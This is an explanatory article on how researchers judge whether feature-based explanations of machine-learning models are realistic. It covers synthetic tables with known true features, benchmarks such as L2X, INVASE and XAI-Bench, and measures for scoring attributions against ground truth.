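# Evaluating whether feature-based explanations are realistic: known features in simple data and the knowledge of experts

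## What is a feature-based explanation, and what would make one realistic?

A feature-based explanation is an account of which inputs mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction, usually with a number for each input. These explanations are part of explainable AI, a field that developed because many accurate models, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, compute their outputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection. When a bank uses a model to turn down a loan, both the bank and the applicant may want to know which inputs led to the result. Someone then has to judge whether the explanation they receive is good.

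Comparing explanations with one another does not settle whether they are realistic, because different methods can disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the main methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Researchers therefore check how much of a separate list of "true features" an explanation recovers. They can get this list by building the data themselves, by working out what the model responds to, or by asking experts in the field. These sources can give different lists even for a table with four columns.

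### From a table of data to an attribution

In a table of data, each row is one case, each column is a feature, and a separate column holds the outcome, or label, the model should predict. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model is a fixed function f that turns a row x into a prediction f(x). A feature attribution for that prediction is a list of numbers e₁, …, e_D, one per feature, where e_j estimates the importance of feature j. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines it in nearly the same way. The method that produces the numbers is called an explainer.

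A linear model multiplies each column by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients can serve as attributions if the columns share a scale. Permutation importance, which works with any model, shuffles one column across the rows and measures how much worse the predictions get. LIME makes many altered copies of a single row, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The small model's coefficients are the attribution. SHAP starts from the average prediction, reveals the row's features one at a time, credits each with the resulting change in the prediction, and averages that credit over every order in which the features could be revealed.

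LIME and SHAP measure different quantities. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes LIME's numbers as how important each feature is to the model near one case, and SHAP's as how far each feature moves the prediction from the average. The paper adds that evaluations generally ignore this difference and judge both methods by importance to the model.

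### A loan model with four columns

Suppose a researcher invents a table of loan applicants, with all amounts in thousands. Half the applicants earn 20 and half earn 30, half owe 30 and half owe 40, and every combination of income and debt is equally common. The researcher gives each applicant a repayment score of 2 × income − debt. The table also includes payroll tax, which is a fixed share of income and so an exact copy of it after rescaling, and shoe size, which the researcher draws at random.

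| Applicant | Income | Payroll tax (rescaled) | Debt | Shoe size | Repayment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 42 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 40 | 39 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 30 | 38 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 30 | 43 | 10 |

A model trained on this table might compute income + tax − debt. It would predict every score perfectly, because tax equals income in every row.

Its coefficients are 1 for income, 1 for tax, −1 for debt and 0 for shoe size, and LIME would recover about the same numbers if it altered the columns separately. Shuffling any one of the income, tax or debt columns raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 50, while shuffling shoe size leaves it at 0. Applicant A's score of 20 is 5 above the average of 15, and SHAP divides this difference into +5 for income, +5 for tax, −5 for debt and 0 for shoe size.

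SHAP's numbers for applicant A are a local attribution because they explain one prediction. The coefficients and the permutation scores are global because they describe the whole model. Averaging local attributions can produce a global one, but positive and negative values may cancel. Debt counts −5 for applicant A and +5 for applicant C, and a plain average over all applicants is zero for every column. The average of the absolute values is 5 for income, tax and debt, and 0 for shoe size. The distinction between local and global attributions matters when researchers compare explainers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a new explainer for tables, reports that on real data its method explained single rows better than the others did, while the global rankings from the methods were within about 1.7% of each other on AUC, a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two classes.

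SHAP also requires a choice, rarely visible to users, about how to fill in missing features. Write v(S) for the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The credit for feature j is the average, over all orderings, of v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S), where S holds the features that came before j. Computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. Marginal SHAP takes these from other rows, whether or not they fit the known features, so it can run the model on an impossible applicant with an income of 30 and a tax entry of 20. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the known features. For applicant A, the income of 30 determines the tax entry. Whichever of the two columns comes first in an ordering then gets the full 10 points and the other gets none, so each gets 5 on average.

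For the model income + tax − debt, marginal and conditional SHAP both credit income with 5 and tax with 5. But training could equally have produced a different perfect model, 2 × income − debt. Marginal SHAP then credits income with 10 and tax with 0, whereas conditional SHAP still gives 5 and 5, because the two models agree on every applicant who could exist. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the same general pattern, in which marginal values describe the model's formula and conditional values spread credit among correlated columns.

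*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) accordingly recommends marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring relationships in data. An earlier paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), tested both. For applicants who wanted to understand a model's decision, marginal values were the better guide to changing the prediction. In an experiment aimed at discovery in gene activity data, conditional values recovered more of the true features from a model trained to use few columns. Marginal values caught up when the researchers switched to a model that spread weight over correlated columns. Being "true to the data" in this sense is not the same as recovering the process that produced the data. For example, in the loan table, conditional SHAP assigns credit to tax, which is not in the formula that produced the scores.

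### Three lists of true features

The features an explanation of the loan model should name depend on the standard we use to judge it. The true features are income and debt according to the researcher's formula, but the model's own arithmetic uses income, tax and debt. A loan officer, asked what decides whether people repay, might name income, debt and years in the job.

| Features the explanation names | Checked against the formula | Checked against the model | Checked against the loan officer |
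|---|---|---|---|
| Income, tax, debt | Tax is wrong | All correct | Tax is wrong; years in job missing |
| Income, debt | All correct | Tax missing | Years in job missing |
| Income, shoe size | Shoe size is wrong; debt missing | Shoe size is wrong; tax and debt missing | Shoe size is wrong; debt and years in job missing |

An explanation can therefore be exactly right by one list and wrong by another, whatever measure is used. But the lists agree about shoe size, so a comparison with any of them would detect an explainer that assigned credit at random.

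The formula supplies data-based truth, which is the set of true features taken from the process that generated the data and the labels. Model-based truth is the set of features the trained model responds to. If applicant A's tax entry rises from 30 to 31 and nothing else changes, the output moves from 20 to 21, so tax belongs on the model's list even though the altered applicant could not exist. Expert-based truth is what specialists in the field say matters. The officer's list includes years in the job, which is not a column in the table, so no explanation of this model could name it. The missing point is due to the researcher's choice of columns, not the explainer.

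Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish truth based on the data from truth based on the model, and call both "ground truth", the field's usual term. They judge explainers by whether they match the model, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. Velmurugan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review of 65 papers on tables and time series. Of the 20 evaluation criteria they identify, six concern "fidelity to the model" and three concern "fidelity to ground truth". They separate the two groups because a model may not have captured real-world relations correctly. "Fidelity to ground truth" covers both agreement with the training data and agreement with real life. These differ for the loan table, because years in the job may well matter to real lenders but plays no part in the invented data.

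### Faithfulness and plausibility

Discussions of what makes a good explanation center on faithfulness and plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written justifications and attaches one to each of a model's decisions. Its output will sound right but have no connection to what the model did. A loan explainer that printed "income, debt, years in job" for every applicant would also be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness carries legal consequences.

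So faithfulness corresponds to model-based truth, and plausibility to what people, including experts, expect. Plausibility is easier to observe because we can ask people. We can't read the reasoning of most models directly, as we can with the loan model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers therefore assess faithfulness through indirect tests, that these tests rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can change from one task or model to another.

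Plausibility is an unreliable substitute. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that someone who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the explainer failed or correctly exposed a bad model. The officer who sees "payroll tax" near the top of the loan explanation has this problem, and would naturally but wrongly conclude that the explainer had made a mistake. A sensible-looking explanation can also mislead, because a faulty explainer can make a flawed model look sound.

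Dembinsky and colleagues' review of the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI) covers 362 publications and sorts their metrics into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with a ground truth that comes with the dataset. In 50 of these works the dataset is synthetic, meaning that researchers wrote a procedure to generate it, and in the other 69 people annotated it. They treat the comparison as a test of fidelity, their word for faithfulness, if the way the data was produced allows only one rationale. They treat it as a test of plausibility if the ground truth comes from human judgement, since a model may have learned a spurious pattern, or a valid one that the annotators did not think of. Another group, with 12 references, checks explanations against models simple enough to read, which they also count as a test of fidelity.

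Both uses of a dataset's ground truth, they write, assume that a model that predicts accurately must be using the intended rationale. A list of features made from the data, or by people, is evidence about the model only if that assumption holds. The loan model is a counterexample, because its predictions are perfect but it relies on a column that neither the formula nor the officer would name. The review mentions the precaution of scoring only predictions that are correct and confident, but this removes nothing here because every prediction is correct. Dembinsky and colleagues do say that a synthetic dataset should ideally allow only one valid rationale, and that this is not always so in practice. If a dataset allows more than one, comparing an explanation with the generating formula tests agreement with the data, and classifying that comparison as a test of fidelity is hard to defend. A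 redundant feature such as the tax column, which repeats information found elsewhere, creates this problem by giving the model another way to be right.

### What "realistic" could mean

"Realism" has no settled meaning in this literature. Dembinsky and colleagues do not include it among the seven qualities by which they classify metrics, and researchers use related terms inconsistently. Velmurugan and colleagues found that one earlier taxonomy used "coherence" for agreement with prior knowledge and with the real-world importance of features, while another used "faithfulness" for the same thing, which is nearly the opposite of that word's usual sense.

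In ordinary use, a realistic explanation names the features that matter in the world. This definition is easy to apply to invented data because the formula determines which features matter. Income and debt affect the repayment score, while tax and shoe size do not. For real loans, nobody has the formula. *AGOP-IxG* makes the same point about real tables generally, noting that their true attributions are unavailable. Experts can list the features they believe matter, but comparing an explanation with that list directly measures only its plausibility. How far the comparison also measures realism depends on how much the experts know.

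*Evaluating as a human* (Kapteijns, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, studies SHAP explanations for models that classify short texts, where each word is a feature, and proposes realism as one of six criteria. Its definition of realism combines making sense in the real world with being plausible. The measure starts with a domain expert picking keywords for each class, without needing to see the model's predictions or the explanations. For electronic products, these might be brand names, "4G" or "Wi-Fi". A program then computes how similar each word of the text is to the keywords, and an explanation scores well if the most similar words carry the most weight. In the terms used above, this compares the explanation with expert-based truth.

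Kapteijns also interviewed twelve people, six of whom had worked with or studied machine learning. All six without this experience strongly agreed with realism as a criterion, as did four of the six with it. Both groups said a good explanation should rest on true facts, but those without experience meant facts that hold in the real world, while those with experience meant facts that hold for the model. The sample was very small and partly a convenience sample. When the participants later ranked actual explanations, the realism score was a poor predictor of their preferences, as were the scores for the other criteria Kapteijns could measure, including fidelity.

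## How is a table of data built so that its true features are known?

We know the true features of the loan table because the researcher wrote the formula for the repayment score. Benchmarks for explainers follow the same recipe with more columns and some randomness:

1. Choose a distribution for each column, such as the standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and draw the rows from it.
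2. Write a formula that uses some of the columns, and compute a score for every row.
3. Turn the score into a label, with a cutoff or with a random draw whose odds depend on the score.
4. Add columns that play no part in the formula. They can be pure noise, like shoe size, or repeat information from other columns, like payroll tax.
5. Record which columns the formula used. This record is the data-based truth.

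The practice of building tables with known relevant columns comes from feature selection, the older problem of choosing which columns to give a model. Researchers usually test a choice of columns by training a model on them and measuring its accuracy. *Review and Evaluation of Feature Selection Algorithms in Synthetic Problems* (2011) objects that the result also depends on the model, and recommends using tables whose relevant columns are known instead. *Synthetic Data for Feature Selection* (2022) offers a public collection of such tables, with labels computed by digital logic like that in electronic circuits.

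### Four tasks that became standard

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, an explainer that trains a neural network to pick a fixed number of columns for each row. They tested it on four synthetic tasks with ten columns each, and later papers reused these tasks with small changes. Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*, proposed a rival method that can pick more columns for some rows than for others. The INVASE tasks have eleven columns and give each formula its own set, so that researchers can combine two formulas in one table. The right-hand column below follows the version that Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give in *Have We Learned to Explain?*

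| Task | Score s in L2X | Score s in the INVASE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | x₁x₂ | x₁x₂ |
| Ring ("orange skin") | x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² − 4 | x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4 |
| Additive | −100 sin(2x₁) + 2·abs(x₂) + x₃ + exp(−x₄) | −10 sin(0.2x₇) + abs(x₈) + x₉ + exp(−x₁₀) − 2.4 |

The columns are independent standard Gaussians. A row gets label 1 with probability eˢ/(1 + eˢ), so a score of 0 means even odds. (Jethani and colleagues use 1/(1 + eˢ), which only swaps the names of the two classes.)

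In the XOR task, a row with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 has a score of 1 and a 73% chance of label 1. Flipping the sign of either value cuts the chance to 27%. Neither column predicts the label by itself, because the chance is exactly one half when averaged over the other column. This makes the task hard for any method that examines columns one at a time. The labels are also so noisy that even a classifier that applied the formula would be right on only about 63% of rows, so low accuracy here doesn't show that a model has missed the true features. How the table is built doesn't determine whether a model learns the right columns. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on each task and assumed from its error rate that it had learned them.

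In the ring task, label 1 becomes likely when a row lies far from the center in four dimensions. Each squared feature averages 1, so subtracting 4 from the sum of the four squares keeps the two classes roughly balanced. All the explainers that Chen and colleagues compared did nearly as well as possible on this task. On XOR, the best were L2X, SHAP and DeepLIFT, a method designed for neural networks.

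The additive task has four official true features, but in the L2X version their effects on the label differ greatly. The sine term ranges from −100 to 100 and exceeds 10 in absolute value in about 94% of rows, while the other three terms together average about 3. The label therefore depends almost entirely on x₁. An explainer that named only x₁ would have found nearly everything that determines the label, but it would still be marked as missing three features. In the INVASE version, the sine term is only about 2 in size when x₇ = 1, similar to the other terms, so the official list is a fairer standard. Step 5 of the recipe records only whether a column appears in the formula, not how much it affects the labels.

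### The column that decides which formula applies

Chen and colleagues designed their last task so that the true features differ from row to row. They draw x₁ from one of two Gaussians, centered at 3 and −3, with equal probability. A row's label comes from the ring formula applied to columns 2–5 if x₁ was drawn from one Gaussian, and from the additive formula applied to columns 6–9 if it was drawn from the other. Each row's true features are x₁ and the four columns used in its formula.

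The paper's definition of the task pairs the Gaussian at 3 with columns 2–5, but its list of true features pairs those columns with the Gaussian at −3. Anyone who generated the data from one and took the true features from the other would score correct explanations as wrong. A subtler problem is that the label strictly depends on which Gaussian the researcher drew from, and x₁ is a very good but imperfect clue to that.

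The INVASE versions avoid this by using x₁₁ directly. One formula determines the label if x₁₁ is negative, and another determines it otherwise. Jethani and colleagues call x₁₁ a control flow feature and show that the way L2X and INVASE are trained favors leaving it out.

Both methods train two networks together. A selector receives the whole row and chooses some columns, and a predictor receives only those columns and predicts the label. Training rewards correct predictions, and INVASE also penalizes each extra column. Suppose the XOR formula applies when x₁₁ is negative and the ring formula applies otherwise. The selector can choose x₁ and x₂ in the XOR rows and x₃ to x₆ in the ring rows. The predictor can then infer which formula applies from which columns it receives, without x₁₁. Including x₁₁ would increase the penalty without improving accuracy. Jethani and colleagues prove that, under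 such a penalty, the best solution for this kind of training omits control flow features such as x₁₁ whenever each formula uses a distinct set of columns.

Jethani and colleagues also prove that if the row fully determines the label, and there are at least as many columns as classes, the best solution never selects more than one column per row. The selector can classify the row itself and use its choice of column as a code for the answer. They tested L2X on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, where each pixel is a feature. L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor still identified 96% of the digits. They then gave the same pixels to a separate predictor, trained on random subsets of pixels so that it could not learn the code. It identified 11.4% of the digits, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

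On the three INVASE tasks with a control feature, L2X selected x₁₁ in 24%, 31% and 62% of cases, and INVASE in 41%, 47% and 38%. REAL-X, proposed in the paper that reports these results, trains its predictor on random subsets of the columns and selected x₁₁ every time. It also chose more irrelevant columns. On the task that combines XOR and ring, 10.7% of its selections were false, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) presents a later method that also aims to prevent such leaks. It chooses columns one after another and picks x₁₁ first on the task that combines ring and additive.

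Ordinary scores can hide the omission. A selector that always missed x₁₁ but found every other true column on the XOR and ring task would still recover about 73% of the true features, with no false ones. Its predictions could also look excellent. INVASE's own predictor reached an AUC of 0.803 on that task, compared with 0.782 for REAL-X. With an independently trained predictor, INVASE scored 0.740, below REAL-X's 0.774.

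The proofs concern the best possible solution, which real training may not reach, so the omission in practice depends on how training goes. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) reran INVASE and found about 98% of the true features on the XOR and ring task, where Jethani and colleagues had found 81%. On the task that combines XOR and additive, both results were about 80%.

Here the official list was right and the explainers were wrong, but the list could easily have been wrong too. Someone who recorded only the columns in the formula that produced each label would have left out x₁₁ and penalized any explainer that found it. Jethani and colleagues think real data often contain columns like x₁₁. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, an abnormal level means that heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal level may make a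 chest X-ray more useful.

### Columns that move together

Independent columns are convenient but unrealistic. Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, give height and weight as an everyday example of correlated features. To build correlation into a table, a researcher can use a copula, a function that describes how columns depend on one another separately from how each column is distributed. With a Gaussian copula, the researcher draws correlated Gaussian values, converts each one to its percentile, and replaces it with the value at that percentile of the desired distribution. For example, incomes can be skewed and ages evenly spread while the two still tend to rise together.

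In *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a generator on this principle. It produces informative columns, which enter the formula; redundant columns, which are random linear combinations of the informative ones; and nuisance columns, which are pure noise. The nuisance columns serve as a baseline, since any feature that gets less credit than a column of noise is suspect. An S-shaped curve converts the formula's result into a probability, and a cutoff converts that probability into one of two labels.

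Their simplest test used 1,000 rows and the formula y = x₁. A logistic regression learned coefficients of 11.98 for x₁ and 0.04 for the irrelevant x₂, and SHAP's values differed by a similar factor of about a hundred. The other tests used this formula, with both columns between −1 and 1:

y = cos(x₁² · π/180) − sin(x₂ · π/180) + x₁x₂

The formula is approximately x₁x₂, the XOR task again, because over that range the cosine is always within 0.0002 of 1 and the sine never exceeds 0.018 in size.

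Barr and colleagues first gave the two informative columns a correlation of 0.5. SHAP's values shrank, although the formula was the same and the network still separated the classes perfectly. They shrank mostly because the average prediction, from which SHAP starts, had risen. Correlated columns more often have the same sign, so their product is more often positive, which raises the average. When the researchers gave SHAP the uncorrelated rows as its background, the values looked essentially as they had before. They then went back to uncorrelated columns and added two redundant and two nuisance ones. The credit for the informative columns changed substantially, and adding up the credit across the different kinds of columns did not restore the original values, because the redundant columns had changed how SHAP divided the credit. Barr and colleagues therefore claim to know the local attributions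 only for some cases in which the model receives nothing but informative columns.

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, released XAI-Bench, which uses known distributions to calculate Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP approximates. The conditional version of these values requires the model's expected prediction given each subset of the features, which researchers can only estimate on real data, often badly. For Gaussian columns, an exact formula gives the distribution of some columns given the others. If two standardized columns have correlation ρ and we learn that x₂ = a, then x₁ follows a Gaussian with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.5 and x₂ = 2, the mean is 1 and the variance 0.75. XAI-Bench applies the general form of this rule to compute exact Shapley values for a trained model. The number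 of subsets doubles with each added column, from 32 for five columns to about a million for twenty.

Liu and colleagues call these values ground truth, but the values describe the trained model, not the labeling formula. Because they are conditional, they can also be nonzero for a column that neither the formula nor a perfect model uses, such as payroll tax in the loan table. An explainer that correctly gave such a column zero would be scored lower.

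In one experiment with correlations of 0.5 between columns, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on a nonlinear additive formula and measured how closely each explainer's numbers tracked the exact values. SHAPR, a variant of SHAP designed for correlated columns, reached a correlation of 0.930, ordinary SHAP 0.810 and LIME 0.711. L2X scored −0.014, no better than random numbers at 0.004, but the researchers had trained it on only 1,000 rows to save computation, and they note that the original method used a million.

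### True attributions for each row

Researchers can use the slope of the labeling formula to estimate, from the data alone, how much each column contributed to each row's score. The slope for a column is how fast the score changes when that column changes a little. To get the estimate, they multiply the slope by the difference between the column's value in that row and the column's average.

The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG* has three tables, each with 5,000 rows, 20 standardized columns and three classes. Every class has its own score, and a row's label is the class with the highest score after Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added.

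- **Linear:** each score is a weighted sum of x₀ to x₄, with weights between 0.5 and 2 in size and random signs.
- **Sparse nonlinear:** the scores are sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄, and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- **Interaction:** the scores are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅, and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

Five columns matter in the linear and sparse tables and six in the interaction table. The rest are noise. For the linear table, the true attributions follow directly from the weights. For the others, a program moves each column's value up and down by 0.0001 to estimate the slope of the true score, multiplies that slope by the column's value, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

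For the score x₂x₃ + x₄, a row with x₂ = 2, x₃ = 0.5 and x₄ = 1 has slopes of 0.5, 2 and 1. Multiplying each slope by its column's value gives 1 every time, so each column gets a third of the credit. If x₃ is 0 instead, the slope for x₂ becomes 0, and x₃ gets no credit because its own value is 0. All the credit goes to x₄, even though raising x₃ by 1 would add 2 to the score. Slightly changing x₁₁, a control feature, has no effect unless it is almost exactly at the threshold, so a slope-based list would give it zero in nearly every row.

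The benchmark trained one neural network per table and scored five explainers on the test rows that the network classified correctly. The networks' accuracy was 92.1% on the linear table, 85.1% on the sparse one and 84.0% on the interaction one. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and three methods based on the model's slope. Input×Gradient multiplies each input by the slope, Integrated Gradients averages the slope along a path from an average row to the actual one, and AGOP-IxG filters the slope to keep the directions that matter across the training data. In the results table, rank correlation compares the explainer's order of all 20 columns with the true order. Top-k precision is the share of the k most important columns that the explainer also placed in its top k, where k is the number of columns that matter. Noise share is the fraction of credit given to columns whose true attribution is zero.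 All figures are averages over four runs.

| Data | Explainer | Rank correlation | Top-k precision | Noise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.895 | 0.066 |
| Linear | LIME | 0.696 | 0.915 | 0.172 |
| Linear | SHAP | 0.642 | 0.801 | 0.160 |
| Linear | Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.685 | 0.245 |
| Linear | Input×Gradient | 0.521 | 0.643 | 0.299 |
| Sparse | AGOP-IxG | 0.516 | 0.514 | 0.244 |
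| Sparse | SHAP | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.409 |
| Sparse | Integrated Gradients | 0.403 | 0.441 | 0.453 |
| Sparse | Input×Gradient | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.461 |
| Sparse | LIME | 0.358 | 0.423 | 0.619 |
| Interaction | AGOP-IxG | 0.534 | 0.521 | 0.402 |
| Interaction | SHAP | 0.466 | 0.478 | 0.496 |
| Interaction | Integrated Gradients | 0.432 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Interaction | Input×Gradient | 0.431 | 0.467 | 0.536 |
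| Interaction | LIME | 0.230 | 0.367 | 0.629 |

LIME, which fits a straight-line model, ranked near the top on the linear table and last on the other two. AGOP-IxG did best on most measures, but its creator designed the benchmark. It also multiplies inputs by slopes, which is how the benchmark defines the correct answer. That similarity can't fully explain AGOP-IxG's results, because plain Input×Gradient shares it and came last on the linear table.

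The rank correlations look lower than they should. In the linear table, the 15 noise columns all tie at a true value of zero, but an explainer will almost always give them slightly different numbers. An explainer that ranked the five true features perfectly would therefore reach only about 0.76, so 0.707 is close to the maximum. The maximum may be lower for the sparse table. If its true values use only the score of the row's own class, as the linear formula does, just two or three columns have nonzero values and the maximum is between about 0.52 and 0.62. That choice would also leave out columns that affected the label through the losing classes' scores.

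### Small tables with a rule, and famous ones without

Some small public tables also come with the rule that produced their labels. The MONK's problems, published in 1991 to compare learning algorithms, describe 432 imaginary robots by six attributes. In one of the problems, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. Head shape, body shape and jacket color are therefore the true features of the table as a whole. The true features of a single row are less clear when a robot has both matching shapes and a red jacket, because either would be enough and the rule doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Car Evaluation, another standard table, lists all 1,728 combinations of six attributes and takes its labels from a decision model for rating cars. All six attributes enter that model, so the table has no false features that an explainer could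 wrongly pick.

Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, made a table to test explainers. It has 54 loan applicants and three columns: job condition (x₁, from 2 for no job to 5 for more than three years in one), credit score (x₂, from 0 to 3) and the share of income that goes to debt payments (x₃, from 0 to 3). An applicant with a job gets 8(x₁ − 2)² + 3x₂³ − x₃⁴ + 4 points, one without a job gets 3x₂³ + x₃⁴ + 12, and the lender accepts anyone with at least 32. As printed, the second formula adds points for debt, so an applicant with no job, the worst credit and the heaviest debts would score 93 and get the loan. The researchers did remove ten combinations as unrealistic, and the plus sign may be a misprint. Either way, the formula determines the true features of an invented table, even if a lender would find the results odd.

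A formula with powers in it has no coefficients that can be compared directly with LIME's, so Amiri and colleagues obtained some by running LIME's last step, the linear fit, on rows labeled by the formula. They compared these coefficients with LIME's for two neural networks that classified all 54 rows correctly. LIME's coefficients often put the three features in a different order. This isn't necessarily an error in LIME, because it also runs the network on altered rows outside the 54, where the network's output may not match the formula's.

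Iris and Titanic are also small, familiar tables, but they have no true features in the same sense. Iris contains four measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Botanists identified the species rather than computing it from the measurements. Petal length and width are also so closely correlated that a model can do well with either. The Titanic table records passengers' sex, age, ticket class and whether they survived. Women had priority for the lifeboats, so sex surely mattered, but survival also depended on things that no column records, such as where a passenger was when the boats left. In either table, a column can predict the outcome very well even though nobody knows the complete rule.

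Barr and colleagues point out that methods which generate artificial data by copying a real table's statistics lack the full process connecting the features to the label. To get a known rule for a table of wines, Liu and colleagues generated artificial wines with the same correlations as the real ones and labeled them with a nearest-neighbor model, which rates each wine by the real wines most similar to it. But the model may not weigh a wine's properties as the original tasters did.

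## How is an explanation scored against a list of true features?

Researchers can score an explanation against a list of true features in many ways, and these can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose a table has four columns with true weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0). Explanation A is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), which identifies the right two columns but ranks them in the wrong order. Explanation B is (0.55, 0.2, 0.25, 0), which ranks the right column first but puts a column with a true weight of zero second.

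### Lists, rankings and weights

The simplest measures compare the k columns with the largest attributions to the list of true features. Let m be the number of true features and h the number of them among those k columns. Precision is the share of the k columns that are true features (h/k), recall is the share of true features that are among the k columns (h/m), and the false discovery rate is the share of the k columns that are not true features (1 − h/k).

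Other measures compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation replaces each weight with its rank and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. Rank-biased overlap emphasizes agreement at the top of the rankings. It finds the fraction of the first l entries that both rankings share, for l = 1, 2, 3 and so on. It then takes a weighted average of these fractions, where each weight is p times the previous one and p is below 1. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets p to 1 − 1/D.

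A third group uses the weights themselves. In the table, eⱼ is the explanation's weight for column j and tⱼ is the true one.

| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, k = 2 | h / k | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall, k = 2 | h / m | 1 | 0.5 |
| False discovery rate, k = 2 | 1 − h / k | 0 | 0.5 |
| Precision, k = 1 | h / k | 1 | 1 |
| Most important feature correct | top column of e = top column of t | No | Yes |
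| Rank correlation | correlation of the ranks | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Rank-biased overlap | (1 − p) Σ pˡ⁻¹aₗ + pᴰ | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Share of attribution on true features | Σ abs(eⱼ) over true features / Σ abs(eⱼ) over all | 1 | 0.75 |
| Euclidean distance (lower is better) | √Σ(eⱼ − tⱼ)² | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Cosine similarity | Σeⱼtⱼ / √(Σeⱼ² · Σtⱼ²) | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Explanation A scores better on most measures, but B scores better on naming the most important feature and on rank-biased overlap (with ties in column order). B is better for someone who can look into only one column, while A is better for a researcher deciding which columns to keep.

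Unlike cosine similarity and the share of attribution, distance changes if an explainer doubles all its weights, so it makes sense only when both sets of weights are on the same scale.

*PARs* (Feng, 2023) uses a version of recall called the hit rate, which can allow the explainer extra guesses. HitRate@P% is the number of true features among the explainer's top P% × m columns, divided by m, the total number of true features. If the true features are columns 2 and 6 and the explainer ranks the columns 2, 3, 6, 1, 5, 4, the hit rate is 0.5 at 100% and 1.0 at 150%. Feng altered one to three columns in normal rows from 17 public tables and tested how well explainers found the altered columns. The paper's own method scored highest at 100%, with 0.66 against 0.62 for a rival, ATON. At 150%, ATON scored 0.71 and the paper's method 0.70.

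### Six agreement measures

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based a set of measures on interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 24 said that the values from different explainers are not directly comparable, since LIME and SHAP compute different quantities. They cared instead about which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. The measures compare two explanations, and OpenXAI, a public benchmark, uses them to compare an explanation with known weights.

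| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k lists / k | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | features in both lists at the same position / k | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | features in both lists with the same sign / k | 1 | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | features in both lists with the same position and sign / k | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over chosen features | 0.78 | 0.63 |
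| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of chosen features in the same order / all pairs | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The scores use k = 2 for the first four measures and all four columns for the last two. B scores best on the measures that depend on exact position. A gets zero on rank agreement because it swaps two columns, and an explanation that named two false columns would get the same score.

When true weights are tied, a pairwise rank agreement score can depend on the order of the columns in the table. The formula counts a pair as correct if the explanation and the true weights agree on whether the column listed first is more important than the other. Columns 3 and 4 have equal true weights, so column 3 isn't more important, but B gives it more credit and gets the pair wrong. If B had put its stray 0.25 on column 4 instead, the mistake would have been equally bad, but B would have got the pair right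 and its score would have risen to 0.83. Invented tables often have such ties because they contain many irrelevant columns with true weights of zero.

### Chance levels

B's top-2 precision of 0.5 sounds like partial success, but a random ranking would do as well. Each true feature lands in the top k of a random ranking with probability k/D, so the expected number of hits is

m × k / D

which gives an expected precision of m/D and an expected recall of k/D. With four columns, two of them true, and k = 2, the expected number of hits is 1. Of the six possible pairs of columns, one contains both true features, four contain one and one contains neither. Even A's perfect score would occur by luck one time in six.

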